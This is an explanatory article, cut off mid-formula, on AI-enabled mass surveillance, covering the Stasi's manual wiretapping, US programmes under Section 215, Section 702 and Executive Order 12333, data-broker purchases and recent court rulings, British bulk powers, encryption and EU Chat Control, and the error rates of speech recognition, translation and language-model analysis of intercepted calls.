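# AI-enabled mass surveillance by governments and technology firms, and the loss of privacy as a catastrophic risk

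## What mass surveillance is, and why human attention used to limit it

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of large numbers of people, most of whom are not suspected of anything. States have done it by opening mail, tapping telephones and recruiting informers, and more recently by collecting the records that phones, bank cards and websites produce. For most of that history, human attention limited surveillance. Agencies could capture more calls, letters and records than their staff could listen to or read, so most people could count on nobody looking at theirs. AI systems can now do much of the reading. The dispute over AI surveillance is about how much of the old protection remains and what a government could do once it is gone.

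### The terms

Targeted surveillance starts from a particular person, account or telephone, as when the police get an order to listen to one suspect's line. Bulk collection gathers data about many people without first naming a target, and analysts search it afterwards. In *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the civil liberties lawyer Cindy Cohn write that the United States began moving from individual wiretaps towards bulk methods, such as tapping the internet backbone, in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The fear then was that the enemy could be anyone, anywhere, and the government responded by trying to watch everyone. "Mass domestic surveillance" means large-scale collection or analysis of data about a country's own residents, though people disagree about whether the term covers data that an agency buys or picks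 up incidentally while watching foreigners.

The content of a communication is what people say or write in it. Metadata records who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where. Metadata can be revealing even without the content. If someone calls a cancer clinic, then a sister, then a life insurer, anyone who sees the call records could guess that the caller has cancer.

Privacy here means control over what others can learn about oneself. People can lose it even if nobody publishes their secrets, as long as somebody else could find them out at will. Much of the privacy that people have in practice comes from practical obscurity, which means that facts about them can be found, but finding them takes too much time and money to do widely. Ten years of posts under a pseudonym, or a divorce file in a courthouse basement, are open to a determined investigator, but few people attract one. Because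 this protection depends on searches being slow and expensive, it can disappear without any change in the law.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read, summarise, translate, classify and answer questions. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Computers can use embeddings to search by similarity of meaning, so a search for "anger at the mayor" can find a message that contains neither "anger" nor "mayor".

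Precision and recall measure how well such a system finds what its operator wants. Precision is the share of the system's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it flags. Suppose a store of messages contains 100 real threats. If a system flags 1,000 messages and 50 of them are real threats, its precision is 5% and its recall is 50%. The base rate is the share of the whole population that has the trait being sought. When it is very low, even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms.

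### East Germany: surveillance by hand

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, came about as close as any organisation to watching a whole country with human labour. Gieseke, in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook of the German Federal Archives, puts its full-time staff at 91,015 on 31 October 1989. It also had about 189,000 informers that year, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). In a country of 16 million, that was roughly one full-time employee for every 176 inhabitants and one informer for every 85.

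The headcount overstates how many people were watching. Only about 51% of the staff had operational duties, even in a broad sense, and the rest supported them or were still in training. In the 1980s guards made up 22% of the ministry, more than the 15% who worked as political-operational officers. Gieseke also shows that staff numbers grew by 123% between 1968 and 1982, and the telephone-tapping department by 271%. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a freeze, citing the state of the economy and the small birth cohorts then reaching working age. Growth slowed from about 4% a year to under 2%, but didn't stop until 1987. The ministry ran short of money and recruits even though the law restricted it less than most secret police forces.

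The tapping department, known as Department 26, shows most clearly how human attention limited surveillance. At the end of 1989 it had more than 400 staff at the Berlin headquarters and about 600 in the districts, according to Schmole's 2006 history of the unit, *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*. In the 1960s its listeners wore headphones and wrote conversations out by hand. When they had tape, they replayed it repeatedly to separate useful information from talk about relatives' troubles. The department later automated the recording but hardly any of the listening. By the late 1980s it could run nearly 20,000 taps at once in East Berlin alone.

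The offices transcribed only a small share of the calls they monitored. In the first nine months of 1989, the Leipzig office reported 248,325 monitored calls and 14,945 transcripts, or about 6%. The office in Karl-Marx-Stadt, now Chemnitz, tapped 444,000 calls and transcribed 10,266, a little over 2%.

Those percentages do not prove that the listeners were overwhelmed, because most telephone calls contain nothing of interest to a secret police force, and an officer may have heard a call and sensibly discarded it. On one day in October 1978, one of the department's evaluation units recorded 783 calls on fourteen lines between West and East Berlin and drew from them 33 items it considered operationally significant, along with 92 reports on mood and opinion. Somebody still had to listen to the other calls to know that they were worthless, which took most of the labour. There is more direct evidence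 on Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's document site, which records that in the early 1980s the department lacked the staff and the means to carry out its surveillance orders inside the country, and that it lost its work against the West in 1983 as a result.

Schmole notes that the department also erased its tapes after a short time. An officer who became interested in someone in May could not review that person's calls from January unless a colleague had thought them worth writing up.

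Letters presented the same problem. By Stasi-Mediathek's count, the Stasi had 2,192 officers inspecting mail in October 1989. Staff in postal uniforms worked in concealed rooms at the country's 15 letter-sorting offices. According to the same source, they filtered all letters against set criteria and closely inspected only certain categories, such as international post and letters to and from East Berlin.

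### The Snowden disclosures and Section 215

Digital storage removed the Stasi's shortage of tape. On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published the first of a series of articles drawing on classified documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The article reported a secret court order to the telephone company Verizon. The order required "all call detail records", including those for local calls, on a continuing basis, and other large carriers had been receiving similar orders for years, according to Cato Unbound, an online journal of debate.

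The fullest public account of the programme is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent bipartisan agency within the executive branch whose members had access to classified briefings and documents. The NSA began collecting telephone metadata in bulk in late 2001 on presidential authority alone. From May 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, with approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and hears the government's side. The records gave the date, time and length of each call and the numbers at either end, but not the content of the calls. The NSA kept them for five years.

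Before an analyst could query a number in the database, one of 22 designated officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number had links to terrorism. The query started from that number, the "seed", and returned every number in contact with it (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second), and every number in contact with those in turn (the third). If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one seed would lead to 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and 1,000,000 at the third. Real contact lists overlap a lot, so the true figure would be lower, but suspicion about one number could still give analysts access to the calling records of a great many people.

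A second programme, which early press reports called PRISM, collected the content of communications. It rested on Section 702 of a different statute and, at least formally, required named targets whom the government reasonably believed to be foreigners outside the United States. Americans' messages could still be collected when they wrote to a target. People often confuse PRISM with the first programme, which covered nearly everybody but held no content. According to CNAS (2016), a report from a Washington defence think tank, collection was orders of magnitude greater than most Americans had believed, but imprecise reporting helped create an impression of indiscriminate collection on ordinary people.

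PCLOB concluded that Section 215 gave the telephone programme no adequate legal basis. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and calling a whole nation's records "relevant" to an investigation made the word meaningless. The companies had to supply new records daily, although the statute concerned records they already held. The statute also allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain the records. Schneier and Cohn recount that a federal appeals court also rejected the government's reading in 2015, and later that year Congress ended the indiscriminate collection through the USA Freedom Act but left a great deal of narrower collection in place.

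The board also found no instance in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It found only one case in seven years in which the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, and that suspect was not planning an attack.

Two explanations have been offered for why so much data yielded so little. The journalist James Ball, who worked on the Snowden documents for *The Guardian*, argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the NSA wanted to "collect it all" but could not analyse that much material in real time. PCLOB gave a different reason, that the programme largely duplicated information the FBI was already gathering by other means. AI would have made the programme more useful if the NSA was short of analysis, but would have added little if the records held little that was new about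 terrorism.

Section 215 is therefore weaker evidence than the Stasi's telephone statistics that human attention limited surveillance. Computers could already trace contacts through metadata in 2013, and the NSA's rules and staffing both restricted what analysts looked at. The board found that the records sometimes supplied extra leads about the contacts of people investigators already knew. This was a modest benefit in counterterrorism, but it would be more useful to a government that wanted the names of everyone around a journalist or organiser it disliked.

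### Schneier's distinction between surveillance and spying

Schneier's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, from December 2023, was a clear early statement of the idea that AI changes this picture. It distinguished surveillance from spying, which people usually conflate. A private detective hired to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought. A detective hired to spy on the person plants a bug and reports what was said.

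Surveillance in this sense used to require someone to follow the target. Phones, payment cards and apps now record the same information about everybody as a by-product, and cheap storage lets companies and agencies keep it. Spying remained labour-intensive because, although tapping a line had long been easy, a person still had to listen to the conversation and make sense of it. Keyword filters, such as those that Chinese censors applied to social media, were a crude substitute, and users evaded them easily.

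The distinction is similar to the one between metadata and content, but not identical. Schneier, for example, counts purchases and reading habits as surveillance, and these can be more intimate than most conversations. The two categories differ mainly in the labour they used to take. A database query can retrieve some facts about a person, while others require somebody to understand what was meant.

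In his view, generative AI supplies the understanding. It can summarise an hour-long meeting on a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic. He expected that spying, like surveillance, would be done in bulk, and that officials would be able to search past conversations to find out who had discussed a subject in the past month, who was planning to attend a protest, or who passes instructions to whom inside an organisation. Department 26 could have answered such questions only for the lines it had tapped and the calls its staff had written up.

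The essay is a forecast, and it contains no figures for cost or error. Schneier conceded that the tools of 2023 missed important things and got others wrong, but replied that human listeners do too, and that nobody can copy a human listener a million times. The comparison with human error is weaker than it looks, because a mistake repeated across a whole population does more damage than one officer's mistake. The forecast also assumes that the agency already has people's conversations. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, prevents the company carrying the message from reading it. An agency that relies on that company can't read it either, however good its software is.

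### Three claims

The argument that AI surveillance could be a catastrophe combines three claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

One claim is that AI can end practical privacy by making it so easy to learn what almost anyone says, does and believes that practical obscurity stops protecting people. This claim is about what the technology makes possible in principle, given the data that states and companies hold or can get.

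Another claim is that present AI is enough to end practical privacy. Ball agrees, calling pervasive surveillance "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". In his hypothetical scenario, federal agents prepare for a protest by matching anonymous accounts to real names through data bought from brokers, sending AI personas into the organisers' chat groups, and loading the names into facial recognition systems before anyone marches. He maintains that every component already exists and is in widespread use. Someone could accept that AI will eventually end practical privacy and still think that today's systems are too error-prone, or too dependent on data that agencies lack, to do it.

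The remaining claim is that the result could be catastrophic, meaning severe harm to a whole society that is very hard to reverse. A leaked medical file or a wrongful arrest can ruin a life without being catastrophic in this sense. It would be catastrophic if a government could identify every potential opponent early enough to prevent any opposition from forming, and nobody could then remove that government. PCLOB saw a milder version of this danger in the telephone programme. It thought the programme shifted the balance of power between the state and its citizens, but found no evidence that anyone at the NSA was using the records to harass or blackmail people.

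East Germany complicates this last claim, because its government fell while the Stasi was close to its greatest size. Citizens occupied the ministry's Erfurt offices on 4 December 1989 and stormed its Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990, according to BStU, the authority that looked after the Stasi's files. Surveillance may have failed to save the regime because the Stasi's 91,000 employees could not read enough, in which case AI might have changed the outcome. The regime may instead have fallen for reasons that no amount of reading would have changed.

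## Where the data come from and what the law lets agencies collect

An AI system can analyze only data that somebody has collected, and some kinds of data are much easier to collect than others. An American intelligence agency can order an email company to hand over a foreigner's messages and buy Americans' location histories from a broker, but it will struggle to get the text of an encrypted chat between two careful people. The United States is the best-documented case because Edward Snowden leaked classified documents and Congress requires the intelligence agencies to publish some figures each year.

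### Orders to American companies under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the authority behind PRISM, lets agencies compel American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over foreign targets' communications. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves annual certifications that set the scope of collection. The agencies then choose individual targets without a judge's approval and designate them by phone number or email address.

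The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 349,823 targets in 2025, up about a fifth from 291,824 in 2024, according to its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Targets do not have to be terrorism suspects. In 2024 Congress expanded the legal definition of foreign intelligence to include the international trade in synthetic drugs, opioids and cocaine, and the court approved a certification for that purpose in April 2025.

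These figures count targets, not messages. The surveillance court said in an October 2011 opinion that the programme was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year, at a time when it had far fewer targets. If every target in 2025 corresponded with 50 people and none of those contacts overlapped, the collection would have included messages from about 17 million other people. Some of the targets' contacts are Americans, and the agencies keep their messages as "incidental" collection. ODNI's summary of the year's statistics shows how often agencies searched the collected messages for Americans, but not how many Americans have messages in the collection.

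Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not act, CBS News reported in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. But collection continues under a certification from March, which the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, expects to last until 17 March 2027.

Section 702 gives agencies the content of messages, which they would need to monitor the whole domestic population with a language model, but among Americans, it covers only those who write to someone on the target list. People with family, colleagues or sources abroad are much more likely to have their messages collected than people whose contacts all live in the United States.

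### Interception abroad under Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs intelligence work that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not cover, mainly interception outside the United States. No court approves what agencies collect under the order. An agency may record everything that passes through a foreign network and decide later what to look at.

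The clearest known example is SOMALGET, an NSA surveillance system. In May 2014 *The Intercept*, citing Snowden's documents, reported that the NSA was using it to record the audio of virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and was keeping the recordings for up to a month. The Bahamas is a friendly country that had fewer than 400,000 people at the time. The NSA reportedly used access that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had obtained for ordinary wiretaps, and NSA documents described the islands as a test bed for the system.

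Unlike the Stasi's Department 26, SOMALGET's users could go back to anyone's calls for up to a month. The recordings would also have included American tourists' calls. SOMALGET shows that an agency could record a small nation's telephone calls more than a decade ago, and that American law did not require a judge's permission. It does not show how many of those calls anyone listened to.

### Buying data from brokers

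Section 702 and the executive order both start from foreigners. Purchases let an agency begin with Americans.

Commercially available information is data about people that agencies buy instead of demanding under a legal order. Much of it starts with advertising. When an app has space for an advert, it can send the phone's advertising identifier and location to many companies that might bid for the space, and some of them keep what they receive. Other apps contain a data company's code, which collects the same information directly. Brokers combine and sell the data.

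The US military buys commercial data, and Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* collects the main press reports. Motherboard found in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that the Defense Intelligence Agency received smartphone location data that included devices in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic. The database grows by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing history and the contents of their communications.

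The Department of Defense acknowledges that it buys such data but has not revealed how much. It says the purchases do not count as mass domestic surveillance. During the Vietnam War, the Army used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, fewer people than a single contract with a data broker can now cover.

The Section 215 telephone programme, which Congress ended in 2015, gave the NSA only call records, whereas brokers sell data on location, browsing, financial transactions, social media posts and app use. But the brokers' coverage is less complete. Nearly everyone's calls went through a large phone company, while brokers get data only on people whose apps and settings allow it. Since 2021, iPhone apps have needed the owner's permission to read the advertising identifier, and many owners refuse.

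### Carpenter and Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause before they search for evidence of a crime. The amendment long offered little protection for records that people leave with companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cancelled cheques and deposit slips because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine, and the government relied on it to defend the bulk collection of call records under Section 215.

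The doctrine made more sense when people gave companies only a few kinds of records, before their phones began sending them far more. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend it to cell-site records, which show the towers a phone has connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be.

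The Court answered that question on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police in Virginia were looking for a man who had robbed a credit union in 2019. They obtained a geofence warrant, which asks a company for the phones that were near a place at a given time instead of naming a suspect. Google's Location History service had more than 500 million users and recorded each phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The warrant had three steps:

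- Google gave police anonymised data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19.
- Officers picked out nine and received two hours of their movements, including movements outside the circle. Some of these led to homes, a school and a hospital.
- Officers then asked for names, and got three. One was Okello Chatrie.

Justice Jackson noted in a concurrence that the officers first asked for more data and account details on all 19, and cut the list only because Google insisted.

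The justices decided, six to three, that getting this data was a search. Justice Kagan's majority opinion set the third-party doctrine aside for two reasons taken from *Carpenter*. Location records reveal far more than bank slips or dialled numbers, and users do not really "share" them with Google in the sense of wanting Google to see them. The government had argued that two hours of data were too little to matter. Kagan replied that two hours are enough to show who visited an abortion clinic or attended a political rally, and that a two-hour limit does little to restrain police who can choose any two hours from a complete record.

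The ruling does not forbid geofence warrants, and the Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether this one was valid. The ruling also came too late to affect the method at issue, because Google had moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. That change may have protected more people from geofence searches than the ruling will.

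### Whether the rulings cover purchases

Agencies hold that *Carpenter* limits only what the government can force a company to produce, so it does not cover data that a company chooses to sell. On this view, an agency that pays a broker the same price as advertisers and investors is doing only what any other customer may do. The wording of *Chatrie* gives them some support, since Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also argues that the data it buys carry advertising identifiers, not telephone numbers.

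Jake Laperruque and Katelyn Ringrose (2026), two privacy lawyers and policy specialists, reply in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that payment should make no difference. They point out that the Court asked whether the phone's owner had truly shared the information. Someone whose torch or prayer app passes their movements to a broker has shared them even less knowingly than someone who turned on Location History. They also rely on the majority's statement that ordinary phone use does not amount to sharing private information "which then can be freely passed on to the government".

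The disagreement is over whether the constitutional harm lies in forcing the company to hand over data or in learning where the person went. Most of the reasoning in *Chatrie* is about what the government can learn, which favours the critics. But both cases involved compulsion, and courts usually decide no more than the facts require. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that neither case settled the question. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls *Chatrie* narrow and incremental, and suggests that data purchases may fall outside the Fourth Amendment altogether unless the law changes dramatically.

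A test case would take a long time. Purchases are secret, so the people affected seldom learn of them, and Chatrie's challenge reached the Supreme Court seven years after the search. Congress could act sooner, and bills to require a warrant are pending.

A win for the critics might not cover everything that brokers sell. The Court did not overrule *Miller* and *Smith*. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, asked why the location data that Chatrie gave to Google were not "truly shared" when a person's bank records are. As long as that distinction remains, an agency that lost access to location data could still argue that it may buy payment histories.

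### Merging the government's own records

The state holds tax returns, benefit claims, immigration files and driving licence records, which people have to supply. Traditionally, keeping these records in separate agencies helped protect people's privacy. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing between agencies, with a broad exception for any "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which an agency collected the records. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agency heads to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records within and between agencies, citing waste and fraud.

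Merging databases makes the existing facts about people far more useful, even though it adds no new ones. A typical system looks for an identifier that two databases share, such as a name or telephone number, and joins the matching entries. Just Security describes how ICE used FALCON-SA, a tool from the software company Palantir, to link government and commercial records this way and find previously unknown connections between people and organisations. Intelligence agencies have used Palantir's Gotham platform for "pattern of life" analysis, which works out a person's routines, associates and regular movements.

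This also weakens ICE's argument about advertising identifiers. A phone that spends most nights at one address and most working days at another probably belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second. A broker may not know the person's name, but a tax authority has it on file with both addresses. Data that are anonymous when the agency buys them may stop being so once it compares them with records it already has.

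### British bulk powers

Britain permits much of the same collection but writes it into a statute, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act expressly lets the intelligence services intercept communications, acquire communications metadata and hack equipment, all in bulk. It also lets them hold "bulk personal datasets", in which most of the people are of no intelligence interest. A minister issues the warrant for bulk interception, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. Bulk interception has to aim at communications with an overseas connection, and the agencies need a separate targeted warrant to select the messages of someone in Britain to read.

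A British judge reviews bulk interception warrants, while no American court reviews collection under Executive Order 12333. A British intelligence service also needs a warrant or other authorisation to keep and examine a dataset, however it acquired the data, even if it bought them openly. The amount collected can still be large under these rules. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's earlier system had violated the right to private life, but it accepted bulk interception in principle if independent safeguards apply at every stage.

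### What end-to-end encryption keeps from a collector

End-to-end encryption is the main technical obstacle to collecting the contents of messages. An order to the company that carries them or a tap on the cable yields only scrambled data. In October 2026 the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in a criminal case. It could supply only the time when the user created the account and the date the account last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

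A collector still has several ways round the encryption, and some of them are cheap:

- **Metadata.** The service has to know where to deliver a message, and many services keep more records than Signal does. Phone networks and internet providers have records of their own.
- **Backups.** A phone may copy its messages to a cloud account to which the company holds the key. Apple's transparency report lists device backups, photos and email among the cloud data that a surveillance-court order can require. Encrypted backups avoid this, but a user who loses the password may lose the data too.
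- **Public posts.** Encryption does nothing for things that people publish, and a movement that wants new members has to publish a good deal.
- **Other members of the group.** Everybody in a chat can read it and pass it on. If each of 200 members independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one would is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.
- **Compromised phones.** Spyware such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, reads messages on the phone itself, after the phone has decrypted them.

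Spyware defeats encryption completely, but it is poorly suited to watching millions of people. The software flaws it exploits are expensive, and the more phones an agency attacks, the sooner someone notices and the manufacturer repairs the flaw. For similar reasons, agencies can't place an informer in every family chat. Encryption therefore forces them to go back to choosing targets, which protects the population as a whole more than it protects a dissident whom a capable agency has decided to pursue.

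People lose that protection when they send messages to a company itself rather than use its service to reach someone else. A chatbot has to process a message's text to answer it, so the company running the chatbot normally has the text, just as social networks have their users' posts.

### Client-side scanning and Chat Control

Client-side scanning would make encrypted messages searchable without breaking the encryption. Software on the phone checks each message or picture before it is encrypted and reports anything it is designed to detect. In the simplest version, the software computes a fingerprint of each picture and compares it with a list of fingerprints from known images of child sexual abuse. No such list exists for new images or for adults grooming children, so to detect those the software has to infer what a picture shows or what a conversation means.

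Supporters of scanning on the device want to detect images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organisation, wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers, objects that such scanning is in practice bulk interception spread across every phone. Each phone would contain a tool for searching private messages, and only policy would limit what it searched for. The owner cannot see what is on the list of targeted material, and a government that has had one kind of material added can press for another.

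The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Scanning for a fixed list of known images reveals almost nothing about people who do not have them, so the main objection is that the list might grow. Grooming detection faces a more direct objection, because the software must interpret private conversations from the start. Software that can recognise an adult gaining a child's trust would need different instructions to recognise people planning a strike, but it could run in the same place on the phone.

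The European Union has argued about this since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that included scanning encrypted messages. Opponents call it Chat Control. Interim rules valid until 3 April 2028 let companies scan messages voluntarily but expressly exclude end-to-end encrypted ones. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators on the permanent regulation had also provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to specific users and known material, with a judge's approval.

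The provisional agreement on encryption now looks less likely to hold. In a document leaked on 1 December 2026, Ireland, which chairs the talks among member states, proposes dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), a longstanding campaigner against the proposal, in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators plan to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the interim rules, which exclude encrypted messages, stay in force until April 2028.

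## How language models read communications in bulk, and what it costs

Suppose an agency has recorded a four-minute phone call between two cousins in Beirut, about 600 words of Lebanese Arabic. One of them mentions that everybody is meeting at the fountain on Thursday after work, that Karim is bringing drums, and that people should leave their phones at home. In the Stasi's Department 26, somebody listening on headphones would have had to work out that this was probably about a protest. Software can now transcribe the call, translate it, pull out names, places and plans, check whether it is relevant to a given question, write a summary, and store the result so that an analyst can find it later.

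Agencies say little about how well this works. According to *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report by the British campaign group Privacy International, the heads of the CIA and MI6 said in 2024 that their services used AI to summarise and to find key information "in a sea of data". They gave no error rates. The public evidence on accuracy comes from tests of commercial and downloadable systems, which may be better or worse than those the agencies have.

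### Turning sound into text

A speech recognition system takes in audio and puts out the sequence of words that best fits the sounds, given the patterns of language in its training data. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Speech recognition systems now have low error rates in English. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) compares 86 systems, and as of March 2026 the best got an average of 5.4% of words wrong on clips of up to 30 seconds and 7.3% on longer recordings. Public tests like these probably understate error rates somewhat. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), from the voice company Hume AI, found that some models reproduced a public test's reference transcript even where the audio was missing or contradicted it, presumably because they had memorised the test. On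 Hume's own unpublished recordings, the best of 40 systems got 6.45% of words wrong in ordinary conversation. With background noise, the ten best got 12–20% wrong. Error rates were 1.5 to 2 times as high for people who speak English as a second language, such as many Indians and Nigerians, as for native speakers.

The Beirut call is harder to transcribe. Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (*Sada-ASR*, 2026) tested twelve systems on Arabic in October 2026. Five commercial services got 7–8% of words wrong in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, but 23–34% in Lebanese. Even the best would get about 140 of the cousins' 600 words wrong. Khaled and colleagues work for the maker of one of the other systems, which came second on Lebanese. Some of these errors are harmless, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and the scoring counts legitimate variants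 as mistakes. Spelling variants can't explain the results for Iraqi Arabic in *Arab Voices* (2026), where all 14 models had error rates above 70%, although the best had a rate of about 10% on standard Arabic.

Telephone lines make transcription worse, because they cut off high and low frequencies, compress the sound and sometimes drop it altogether. In *TeleASR-Amharic*, Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026) passed studio recordings of Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages, through simulated phone channels. One model's error rate rose from 41% in the studio to 49% on a good mobile line and 79% on a poor 2G connection. Another model's rose from 32% in the studio to 84% on the good line. Training the first model on more data, some of it distorted to resemble phone audio, cut its error rate on the 2G connection from 79% to 61%. An agency with years of intercepted calls has data well suited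 to this kind of training, so its systems may handle bad lines better than public ones do.

A hidden microphone in a café would produce less accurate transcripts than a tapped phone. When several people were talking in the background and the microphone was across the room, every system tested in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) got at least 39% of the words wrong, and the worst got 95% wrong.

The error rate also gives little indication of which words are wrong. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) examined transcripts of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, each recorded with his own microphone in a quiet room. About 10% of the content was wrong. When the software substituted one word or phrase for another, it changed the meaning 88.5% of the time, though sometimes only slightly. About a quarter of the substitutions changed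 the meaning but still made sense and sounded like the original, so a checker could easily miss them. "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", and a remark about Urdu lessons in Bradford became one about Brazil. The software also supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out.

The system was poor at recognizing names and places. It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, once out of three. This is a serious weakness for surveillance, since an agency usually cares more about who and where than about the rest of the sentence. It is less serious over many calls, because the software may garble a name in one call and get it right in another.

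### Translating it

The translation step turns the Arabic transcript into English. An agency could skip it, because large language models can read Arabic, but an analyst who doesn't know the language needs a translation to check anything.

Machines now translate standard written text about as well as professionals. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined error annotations from an annual translation competition and found that in 2024 the best machine translation beat the human reference in all three language pairs that annotators had examined in detail.

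The remaining failures tend to involve context. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that most leading models get wrong. In one, two nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, and the models translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses. The best model passed only about 42% of the test examples in September 2026, but that figure is a poor guide to performance on everyday text because contributors could submit only examples that nearly all the models had failed. When the researchers told the models what to watch for, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. The models could produce the right translation but did not identify the difficulty on their own. They could easily make the same kind of mistake with a joke or a nickname between two cousins.

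Dialect also causes translation errors. In *LQM* (2026), mistakes of meaning made up 68–92% of total error when models translated Arabic dialects into English, largely because of idioms and local expressions. When the source is audio, speech recognition errors add to the translation errors. In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a study of Nigerian languages, models that translate directly from the audio did better than a system that transcribes first, which suggests that agencies will merge the two steps where they can.

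An agency that relied on automatic scores of translation quality could miss wrong names. Kim and colleagues swapped the names in correct reference translations for other names of the same kind and scored machine translations against both versions. Even the most robust scoring method gave a higher score against the version with the wrong names 23% of the time, and an older, widely used method did so 98% of the time.

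### Extracting, classifying and summarising

To extract information, the operator gives a language model the transcript and a list of fields to fill in. From the Beirut call, the model might return a person (Karim), a place (the fountain), a time (Thursday after work), a plan (a gathering) and an instruction (leave phones at home). The metadata includes the date of the call, so "Thursday" can be converted to a calendar date. Identifying which of the city's many Karims this is takes further steps, which the next section covers.

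Classification takes the same transcript and a question, such as "Are these people planning a public gathering?", and returns a yes, a no or a score. The operator sets the score at which the system flags a call. With a lower threshold, the system catches more calls about public gatherings but also wrongly flags more calls about private events such as weddings. Older classifiers could do this too, but engineers had to train each one on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples of a single topic. With a language model, an official can type a new question in the morning and run it over last year's calls by the afternoon, provided the agency has kept them and has enough computing power.

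The summary might read: "Two relatives discuss a gathering at a fountain on Thursday. Karim will bring drums. Participants are told not to carry phones." A model can add something plausible that nobody said, or drop a "maybe". Transcription errors also become harder to spot, because the summary reads fluently even if the transcript didn't. Harrington and colleagues note that people who check AI summaries may look only at the summary. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* adds that a model may give materially different answers to the same question, and that analysts tend to trust confident prose too much. Linking each sentence of the summary to the matching seconds of audio would help only if somebody listened to the recording.

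If five steps each handled 95% of calls correctly, and their errors were independent, about 77% of calls would get through all five without an error (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). In practice, later steps can correct some earlier errors. If "Brazil" appears in the transcript of a conversation about Yorkshire, a language model may well correct it to "Bradford".

### Searching by meaning

To make the call searchable, another model turns the transcript, or each passage of it, into an embedding, typically a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. A common measure of how close two such lists, **a** and **b**, are in meaning is the cosine of the angle between them:

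similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

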